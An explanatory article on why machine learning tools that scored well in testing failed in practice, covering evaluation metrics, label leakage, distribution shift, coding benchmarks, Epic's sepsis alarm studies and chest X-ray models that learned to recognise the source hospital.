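# Machine learning tools that tested well and failed in use, in medicine and in software engineering

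## How a model is tested, and what can change when it is used

In machine learning, a program called a model adjusts itself to fit a large set of examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A hospital might supply the records of past patients, each labelled with whether the patient developed a certain disease. After training on these records, the model estimates the risk for new patients. Models now read scans, raise alarms on hospital wards, answer medical questions from the public and write program code. Developers test models before release, but some that did very well in these tests later did badly in hospitals or in live software, partly because of what the tests measure.

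### What the scores mean

Most medical models produce a number for each patient, and somebody chooses a threshold above which the number sets off an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags at that threshold. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so each pair of figures applies to only one threshold.

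Researchers who want a single figure that covers all thresholds usually report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a higher number to a randomly chosen ill patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms at the threshold chosen for use. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, trained nine models to detect pneumonia in a widely used public collection of children's chest X-rays. The best model had an AUROC of 0.974 on the official test images. At the threshold the team had chosen beforehand, its sensitivity was above 99%, but its specificity was only about 63%, so it raised a false alarm on more than a third of the normal X-rays.

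Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them will have the event. The AUROC does not measure calibration. Halving every risk that a well-calibrated model predicts would make the risks too low, but the ranking of the patients would stay the same, and so would the AUROC.

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, is more useful to a nurse who hears the alarm. It depends on how common the condition is. In an invented example, two hospitals each run the same alarm on 1,000 patients, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%.

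| | Hospital where 3% are ill | Hospital where 20% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 30 | 200 |
| Correct alarms (60% of the ill) | 18 | 120 |
| Missed cases | 12 | 80 |
| False alarms (17% of the others) | about 165 | 136 |
| PPV | about 10% | about 47% |

In general, the PPV equals sensitivity × prevalence, divided by the sum of sensitivity × prevalence and (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). The model is the same in both columns, and its AUROC would be too if ill patients look alike in the two places. Yet staff at the first hospital answer about ten alarms for each ill patient they find, and they still miss 12 of the 30. For rarer conditions the PPV is much lower. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* warns about this in its own data, where only 0.31% of people had the event. At that rate, about one in ninety alarms from the invented model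 would be correct.

### From the held-out test to the controlled trial

Developers first test a model on held-out data from the same sites or sources as its training data, which is called internal validation. They might set aside a fifth of the records, fit the model to the rest and score it on that fifth. This detects overfitting, in which a model depends on patterns that occur in the training records only by chance. It cannot detect a fault that both portions of the data share.

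Label leakage is one such fault. It occurs when a model's inputs include information that exists only because the outcome is already known or suspected. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) produced it on purpose in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. They trained simple models to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, using 422,534 admissions from MIMIC, a public database of American hospital records. On held-out admissions the AUROC was about 0.97. The codes for brain death and for palliative care were among the strongest predictors, but the hospital finalises its codes only after discharge, too late for any prediction on the ward. The team then examined 92 published studies that used MIMIC to predict an outcome of the same admission, and found that 37 included such codes among their inputs, although the database's documentation warns against it. Nobody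 knows how often this happens with private hospital data, which outsiders cannot inspect.

Held-out data can also share a shortcut with the training data, meaning a feature that predicts the label but is unrelated to what the model should detect. Vangala and colleagues built a model that received only properties of the X-ray image file, such as its dimensions, file size and compression settings, and not the image itself. In repeated internal tests on the training images, it separated pneumonia from normal with a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.992. On the official test images it scored 0.496, about the same as guessing. A developer who tested only on a random portion of the training images could have reported nearly perfect accuracy and missed this failure.

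The usual remedy is external validation, testing on data from sites or sources that played no part in training. It exposes shortcuts that work at only one hospital. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that developers should normally expect performance to drop at this stage, and they trace the problem back to a 1961 diagnostic model that failed on outside data. They also object to the common view that a model that uses shortcuts is cheating. Radiologists also want to know who ordered a film and why, and a model that can infer such things from its inputs will predict better at its home site. That objection seems fair, but the same shortcuts may still fail at another hospital.

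A model that works at a second hospital may still fail at a third. Lasko and colleagues describe models that recovered after developers added the new site's data to the training set, but then did little better than chance at the next site. By "site" they mean a place at a certain time, so the same hospital a few years later counts as a new one. External validation also tends to use old records, which cannot show whether the model will receive the right inputs in the right form in daily use.

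In a silent evaluation, a team runs the model on live cases and records its output without showing it to the staff. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto, for a model that estimates from ultrasound images whether an infant with a swollen kidney will need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50 on new patients between August and December 2020. At the threshold the team had set, it flagged every kidney in the new group.

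The team looked for the cause. The new patients were younger and the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, but adding age and kidney side to the model's inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Most of the drop came from the file format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85, though specificity was still only 32%. After retraining on both sets of data, the model reached an AUROC of 0.91 and a specificity of 54% in a second silent evaluation.

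A review of silent evaluations found large differences in how teams run them and a lack of clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's statement that a tool has passed a silent evaluation unless the vendor also gives details of the evaluation.

Silent evaluation cannot show how staff would respond to a tool's output, because they never see it. In use, they may ignore a correct alarm because the previous nine were false, or they may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. A randomised controlled trial measures the combined effect of the tool and the staff's response to it. The trial randomly assigns patients or clinicians to groups with or without the tool and compares outcomes.

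A trial can also reveal that a model's prediction is wrong for the decision it is meant to guide, which earlier stages cannot easily do. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model that predicted death from pneumonia among hospital patients. In the training data, patients with asthma survived more often than others because doctors were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. The model's predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual hospital care, but the researchers wanted to know who could safely go home. Sending patients with asthma home because of their low predicted risk would be dangerous. Tests on records from other hospitals with the same practice would have confirmed the model's accuracy. So would a silent evaluation, since doctors would have kept admitting these patients.

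Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 randomised trials in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, and 70 reported a positive result on their main measure. This is encouraging, but these are published trials of tools that somebody thought worth a trial, and the share among all tools on sale could be much lower. *AI as an intervention* points out that trials are expensive. Each one covers a particular version of a tool at particular hospitals, and a harm that affects one patient in many thousands will probably not show up. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a six-stage path for models that help choose heart-rhythm drugs, and it therefore places continued surveillance after the trial.

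### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) divides these shifts into the standard types.

- The inputs can change while their relation to the outcome stays the same (covariate shift), as when a hospital starts to save its ultrasound images in another file format.
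- The condition can become more or less common while it looks the same in each patient (label shift). In the data behind *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, against 27 of 103 from Emory University.
- The label can change its meaning, so that the same inputs now go with a different outcome (concept shift). If two hospitals define sepsis differently, the same patient can be a case in one and not in the other.

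Different kinds of shift need different remedies. A change in prevalence is fairly easy to correct in simple models once somebody has measured it. Adjusting the predicted risks cannot repair a mismatch in definitions. Lasko and colleagues attribute to such a mismatch at least part of the drop in performance of the sepsis alarm sold by Epic, an American vendor of health-record software. Different kinds of shift also occur together. Emory's patients were both younger and less often ill than Duke's, and correcting for one kind of shift can leave the other in place.

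### How a coding benchmark works

Developers test code-writing models differently, comparing them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of these models are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and code and generate new text and code. In a typical task, the model receives a program's source code and a description of a fault, and it proposes a change. The benchmark software applies the change to a copy of the program and runs functional tests, which are automatic checks that the program gives the expected output on chosen inputs. Some tests failed before the change and should now pass. The software also reruns tests that passed before, to check that the repair hasn't broken something else. A task counts as solved if all the tests pass, and the score is the share of tasks solved. The best-known benchmark of this type is SWE-bench, which takes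 its tasks from real open-source projects.

A program that passes its tests behaves correctly on the inputs the test writer thought of, but it may still be insecure or hard for another programmer to maintain. Tests can also reject a correct solution, for instance because they require an error message in one exact wording.

One standard scoring rule, pass@k, measures the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. A model whose attempts each succeed one time in five would reach about 89% with ten independent attempts, but a developer without the tests would still have to find out which attempt was right. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that such measures describe only the output, whereas a buyer needs to know whether people achieve more with the tool. They gather 28 documented cases of a gap between measured output and what people achieve.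 The cases establish that the gap exists in several fields, but not how common it is.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. It can let a model score well from memory rather than skill, and it is hard to rule out when both the benchmark and the training data come from public code.

Software companies could follow much the same steps as hospitals. They can try a model on private code, log its proposals without using them, or randomly assign tasks to developers with and without it. Such testing is needed more for coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands by themselves to complete a programming task. In a benchmark, an agent works on a disposable copy, so a destructive command only loses the point for that task. A company may give the same agent access to live data, which such a command could destroy.

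The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a general-purpose AI system will be in practice. The reasons it gives are that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, that models with similar scores can behave very differently with real users, and that no one can test in advance for every way a system might fail. The report covers general-purpose systems, so it is weaker evidence about a single-purpose hospital alarm.

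People tend to call a failure catastrophic when such a gap becomes visible, but they often confuse two meanings of the word. It can mean severe or irreversible harm, such as a patient's death or the loss of data with no backup. It can also mean failure at the main task someone bought the tool to do. The kidney model in Toronto failed completely at its task in the first silent evaluation, but it harmed no one because no clinician saw its output. A tool that performs excellently on average can still cause an irreversible injury.

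## Epic's sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which the organs start to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Treatment works better the sooner it begins, but doctors often cannot tell whether a patient is developing sepsis. Software that monitors every patient's record and warns the staff early might save lives. Epic, which sells health-record software, built such an alarm into its product. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

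### Version 1 and the test in Michigan

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds of model. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory results and orders for antibiotics. The software multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum z into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). To limit overfitting, a penalty during training keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support a large one. Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters recorded at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

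The software scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alarm, and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before anyone outside Epic and its partners published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported that test, which covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, counting only scores from before the onset of sepsis. At the hospital's alarm threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 hospitalisations. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis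 cases.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The positive predictive value is 843 divided by 6,971, or 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight patients with alarms to find one with sepsis. The sensitivity is 843 divided by 2,552, or 33%. An alarm that picked 6,971 hospitalisations at random would have caught about 463 of the sepsis cases, so the model caught about 1.8 times as many as chance would.

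The figure of eight patients also applies only if staff respond to just the first alarm for each patient. If they checked a patient every time the score passed 6, to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### Epic's reply and the dispute over labels

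Epic rejected the conclusion. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had used a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. Epic said that doctors and nurses on the wards would want a higher threshold, and that each hospital should tune the model before using it. The company also denied that the model was secret. A spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare, for *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that its customers' administrators could see the full formula.

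The argument about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the tool would have missed even more than the 67% of sepsis cases it missed in the study. The AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, and whom doctors might otherwise have missed. An alarm is most useful for such patients. However, the model raised alarms in 6,971 hospitalisations, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how quickly a nurse can rule out sepsis and what else the nurse would have done with the time.

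The more basic disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained it in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had labelled its training cases with billing codes, which departments and hospitals assign differently. It had also set the onset of sepsis at the point when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the CDC and of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

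That description seems fair, and it supports Lasko and colleagues' view that the mismatch in definitions caused part of the fall to 0.63. Epic's definition of onset also creates a separate problem, because if sepsis begins when a doctor acts on a suspicion of it, the model learns to predict what doctors already suspect.

Michigan may also have been an unusually hard place for the model. Researchers later compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, across more than 800,000 patient encounters, and it did worse where sepsis, cancer and other existing illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Large teaching hospitals tend to have many such patients, so those buying the model should have expected it to perform worse than Epic's figures suggested.

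### Alarms that follow the doctor's suspicion

A hypothetical case shows why the timing matters. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, and at 10:20 the patient's score rises above 6, which triggers the alarm. At 12:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation counts the alarm as a success because it came 100 minutes before the patient met the criteria, but the doctor has already begun treatment and learns nothing from the alarm.

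This is label leakage, and version 1 was open to it because antibiotics were among its inputs. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured its effect using 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each hospitalisation, they used the patient's highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. Any of these orders can mean that staff already suspect sepsis.

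| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The AUROC of 0.87, though high, has no practical value because it includes scores from after the patient had become septic. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first suspicious order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. The PPV was 5%, and about 5% of all hospitalisations involved sepsis, so a patient with an alarm was about as likely to develop it as any other patient.

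The earliest cut-off affected most cases, because in 84.8% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues suggest that an American national quality measure adds to this by rewarding hospitals for treating sepsis early. Blood cultures made the largest difference of any single order. The AUROC was 0.53 for scores from before the culture order, compared with 0.61 for scores from before the order for fluids. Doctors often order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so a culture order in the record suggests that the patient may have it.

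Besides leakage, the drop may reflect the earlier cut-off, which left the model with less information. A typical patient's record contained 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first suspicious order, against 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model's AUROC fell only because it had less information, more than half of the 0.15 drop in Epic's would have happened without leakage through orders. The comparison is rough, since nursing scores may also reflect a nurse's suspicion. Whatever caused the drop, version 1 gave doctors in Michigan almost no warning of sepsis that they did not already suspect.

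The result in Houston was similar. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits in 2023, when the alarm was live. Among patients who had both an alarm and sepsis, the median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alarms came after the sepsis had begun. Only 7.6% of the 7,183 alarms were followed by sepsis within six hours. When the team counted sepsis at any point in the stay, including before the alarm, the PPV for the same alarms rose to 31.4%.

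### Version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. All four had adapted the model to their own past patients and were using it on the wards. To compare the systems, the team found the score threshold at each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The last row of the table is calculated from the team's figures.

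| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded in the first hour | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if the excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

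The thresholds differ widely even though each system had adapted the model. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, because its patients with sepsis tended to get lower scores. A hospital therefore has to work out its threshold from its own patients. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Even at the best site, about three of every four patients with alarms did not have sepsis.

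These figures depend heavily on the first-hour exclusion. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if the laboratory has not yet returned a complete blood count, a routine test of the blood cells, because the scores vary too much without it. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, so they left out every patient who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count. In Michigan, that removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases, or roughly 580 patients. The model could not have given a usable warning for any of them. If they count as missed, its sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%.

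Leaving these patients out is partly justified, because a person who arrives already very ill may get a doctor's attention at once, and an alarm would then add little. But a hospital manager who reads "60% sensitivity" would probably assume that it applies to everyone who arrives with sepsis. The number of patients excluded also depends on how fast a hospital's laboratory works, so two hospitals with the same model and similar patients could get different results.

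Version 2 is clearly better than version 1. The four systems kept version 1 running silently on the same patients, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Version 1's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and its PPV was between 7% and 14%. This comparison is much safer than comparing the newer AUROCs of 0.82 or 0.92 with the 0.63 from 2021, because the newer studies include many people who visited an emergency department and went home.

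Dutta and colleagues ran a silent evaluation of version 2 of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. About two thirds were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A model can gain a high overall AUROC partly by correctly giving low scores to people with problems like sprained ankles, which does not help a nurse on a ward.

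Label leakage also appears to be a smaller problem in version 2. In the four-system study, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 when the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta and colleagues saw little or no drop when they cut off scores at the order for cultures or antibiotics, but when they used the first lactate order, the AUROC for their main definition of sepsis fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that performance was not significantly worse before clinicians recognized sepsis, but the lactate result is a reason for some caution, because a lactate order was the most common first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis in the Michigan data.

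Testing an alarm that is already live can also make it look more accurate than it is. Both teams counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alarm may prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient may then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch to version 2 and found no significant difference. But version 1 had been setting off alarms in the earlier period, so the check cannot exclude an effect that both versions shared. A silent evaluation avoids this problem, and the one at Mass General Brigham gave similar results, with a PPV of 20% at 60% sensitivity.

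In most of the tests with strong results, the hospitals had retrained the model on their own records, so those tests are not external validation in the usual sense. They do not show whether Epic solved the problem of moving a model between hospitals.

In 2025, more health care organisations still used version 1 than version 2, although version 1 had done badly in independent tests and version 2 had improved on it. Dutta and colleagues report that 125 organisations used version 1 in May 2025 and 78 used version 2. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95, with 731 hospitals between them, used version 2. Both sets of figures come from Epic. They may differ because some organisations switched over the summer, or because the counts were made in different ways.

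### The definition of sepsis

No single test proves that a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to define it using data from hospitals' electronic records. Three definitions are common in the United States. Sepsis-3, which researchers use most, requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening of organ function. Medicare's SEP-1, which hospitals use to report their quality of care, requires organ dysfunction and general signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast heart rate. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which public health officials use to count cases, requires organ dysfunction and a sustained course of antibiotics.

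Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same encounters under all three.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases among 198,494 encounters | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

Changing only the definition of sepsis shifted the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst of the four health systems. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gives the highest PPV, mainly because more than twice as many patients meet it. A vendor could therefore advertise a higher AUROC by choosing SEP-1, without changing the model.

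This makes it hard to compare figures from different studies of sepsis alarms. Wong and colleagues, for example, note that the AUROC of version 2 is generally lower than those reported for some newer systems, such as TREWS. A difference of a few hundredths may mean very little unless both models were scored on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis.

### One score for each patient or one for each prediction

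Version 2 updates its score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays in hospital for two days receives nearly 200 scores. Most studies use only the patient's highest score before sepsis began or before discharge. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with judging each prediction separately. It used 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston in the autumn of 2024, while version 2 was running silently. Tufts had not retrained the model, so this was an external validation.

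Measured per patient, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each correct one. This suggests that it can work reasonably well at a new site by the usual measure. Measured per prediction, its AUROC was 0.62 and its PPV was about 4%, or about 24 false alarms for each correct one.

An invented example shows the reason. At a hospital where a score of 25 sets off the alarm, a patient's score reaches 30 in the third hour of her stay, and a nurse checks her and finds no sign of sepsis. The score drops to 10 and stays there for a day. Then it rises to 28, and six hours later she develops sepsis. The Tufts team's per-patient method takes her highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, which is 28, so it counts one success and leaves out the early alarm. The per-prediction method evaluates each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within the next eight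 hours, so it counts the third-hour alarm as false.

Patients who never develop sepsis add to the difference. If one of them sets off the alarm five times, the per-patient method records one false alarm, because it uses only the highest score, but the staff have to deal with all five. Most patients without sepsis at Tufts also went home within hours, so they had little time to reach a high score. Tuttle and colleagues also object that nobody can carry out the per-patient method in real time, because picking the right eight-hour window for a patient with sepsis requires knowing when the sepsis began.

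Other teams have also judged individual predictions and found a smaller drop. The AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 in the four-system study for sepsis within four hours, and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham for sepsis within eight. Several choices could explain the lower figure at Tufts. Its model had not been trained on local data. The team also began its evaluation two hours after admission, which leaves out some of the early cases, and calculated performance separately for each hour of the stay before averaging. With that method, a model doesn't score higher for predicting more sepsis soon after arrival, when it is most common. The figure of 0.62 is therefore probably near the low end of what other hospitals would see, although all three studies found a drop.

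The better method depends on what happens after an alarm. If the hospital puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, one score per patient is a reasonable summary. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would then need to evaluate four to eight alarms for each case of sepsis. If a nurse must come to the bedside after every alarm to look for sepsis in the next 12 hours, the number rises to between 21 and 35.

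Hospitals often try to reduce this burden by muting the alarm for some hours after it sounds. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alarms. Tuttle and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour pause and found that it reduced accuracy, with the AUROC per prediction falling from 0.62 to 0.53. They think that an early false alarm often silences a later correct one for the same patient. In the invented case above, a long enough pause after the third hour would have hidden the only useful warning. A hospital that mutes alarms should therefore test the model with muting switched on, because the accuracy of the scores alone does not measure the accuracy of the alarms that staff receive.

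### Effects on patients

These studies all measure accuracy or the number of alarms, not whether the alarm reduced deaths, which also depends on how staff respond to it. Even a poor alarm might do some good if introducing it leads a hospital to take sepsis more seriously.

An Epic spokesperson said in 2021 that the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, Healthcare Innovation reported. The spokesperson cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in mortality among sepsis patients.

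Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that showed a possible improvement in outcomes with Epic's model. It compared patients at one centre before and after the introduction of an alert based on version 1, and the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. Dutta and colleagues doubt the result because the study identified sepsis from billing codes. A hospital that starts a campaign against sepsis will look harder for it and find milder cases. If it used to record 100 patients with sepsis a year, of whom 20 died, and now also records 50 mild cases, 2 of them fatal, the mortality rate drops from 20% to about 15% even if the alarm has not saved anyone. The researchers who ran the study presented it as a basis for further research, not as proof.

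Evidence on the speed of treatment is also limited. Kamran and colleagues cite Burgin and colleagues, who found no improvement in how quickly sepsis patients received antibiotics when a hospital used version 1. That fits the finding that the model mostly flagged patients whom doctors had already begun to treat. Wong and colleagues cite a 2022 randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues of a sepsis early-warning system in an emergency department, which aimed to get antibiotics to patients sooner.

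Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms could also lead to unnecessary antibiotics and take staff away from patients who need them more, but they do not count such cases. None of the accuracy studies links a particular death to a missed alarm. Doctors in Michigan usually ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so the alarm was seldom a patient's only protection. On this evidence, version 1 failed at the task hospitals installed it for, but nobody has shown how many patients were worse off as a result. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues both say that researchers still need to study version 2's effect on patients.

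## Chest X-ray models that learned which hospital an image came from

Epic's sepsis alarm did better at some hospitals than at others, partly because their patients differed. Models that read medical images can also fail at a new hospital because they learned to recognize where images came from. Besides the patient's body, an X-ray carries traces of the machine, the way the technician positioned the patient and the software that stored the file, all of which differ between hospitals. If one hospital has many more ill patients than another, a model can score well on images from the two just by identifying which hospital each image came from.

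### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether chest X-ray models work on images from other hospitals. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from Indiana University's network.

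The team used a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns from labelled images which pixel patterns go with each label. They trained one version on NIH images, another on Mount Sinai images and a third on both. They did not train any version on the Indiana images. All the AUROCs below come from patients whose images were not used in training.

| Training images | AUROC on new patients from the same source | AUROC elsewhere |
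|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Performance fell in all five comparisons, but only three of the drops were statistically significant. The other two were for the single-hospital models tested at Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the estimates are rough. The NIH model's 95% confidence interval at Indiana runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with either no drop or a large one.

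The model trained on both hospitals had the best internal score and the largest drop. At a threshold that caught 95% of pneumonia cases in the mixed NIH and Mount Sinai test set, its specificity was 71%. At Indiana, a threshold with about the same sensitivity gave a specificity of 23%. Staff there would have had to review about 77 flagged X-rays to find one with pneumonia.

The joint model's AUROC was 0.931 overall, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The single-hospital models scored about the same on images from their own hospitals. The joint model was therefore no better at finding pneumonia within either hospital, and its advantage appeared only when the test mixed images from the two.

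### Ranking patients by hospital alone

The explanation lies in how common pneumonia was in the two collections.

| | Mount Sinai | NIH | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 14,515 | 1,353 | 15,868 |
| No pneumonia | 27,881 | 110,767 | 138,648 |
| Prevalence | 34.2% | 1.2% | 10.3% |

Suppose a program gives every Mount Sinai image a score of 1 and every NIH image a score of 0, regardless of what the lungs show. The AUROC is the probability that a random image with pneumonia scores higher than a random image without it, counting a tie as half. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai (14,515/15,868, or 0.915), and let b be the share of images without pneumonia that come from the NIH (110,767/138,648, or 0.799).

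- The program ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. The chance of this is a × b, or 0.731.
- The two images tie if they come from the same hospital, with a chance of a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × b, or 0.252.
- In the remaining 0.017 of pairs, the program ranks them the wrong way round.

The AUROC is 0.731 plus half of 0.252, or 0.857. The formula simplifies to (a + b)/2. Zech and colleagues added the same check after outside review of their analysis and obtained 0.861 on their test images. Their confidence interval, 0.855 to 0.866, includes the 0.857 calculated from the full counts.

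The same method shows where the rest of the 0.931 could have come from. Imagine a model that always ranks Mount Sinai images above NIH images, and ranks images within each hospital as well as the joint model did. It would score the full 0.731 from pairs that the hospital alone puts in the right order, plus 0.805 of the tied pairs from Mount Sinai and 0.733 of those from the NIH, for a total of about 0.93. Recognising the hospital almost perfectly would therefore be enough to explain the joint model's score, though this does not prove that the model worked that way.

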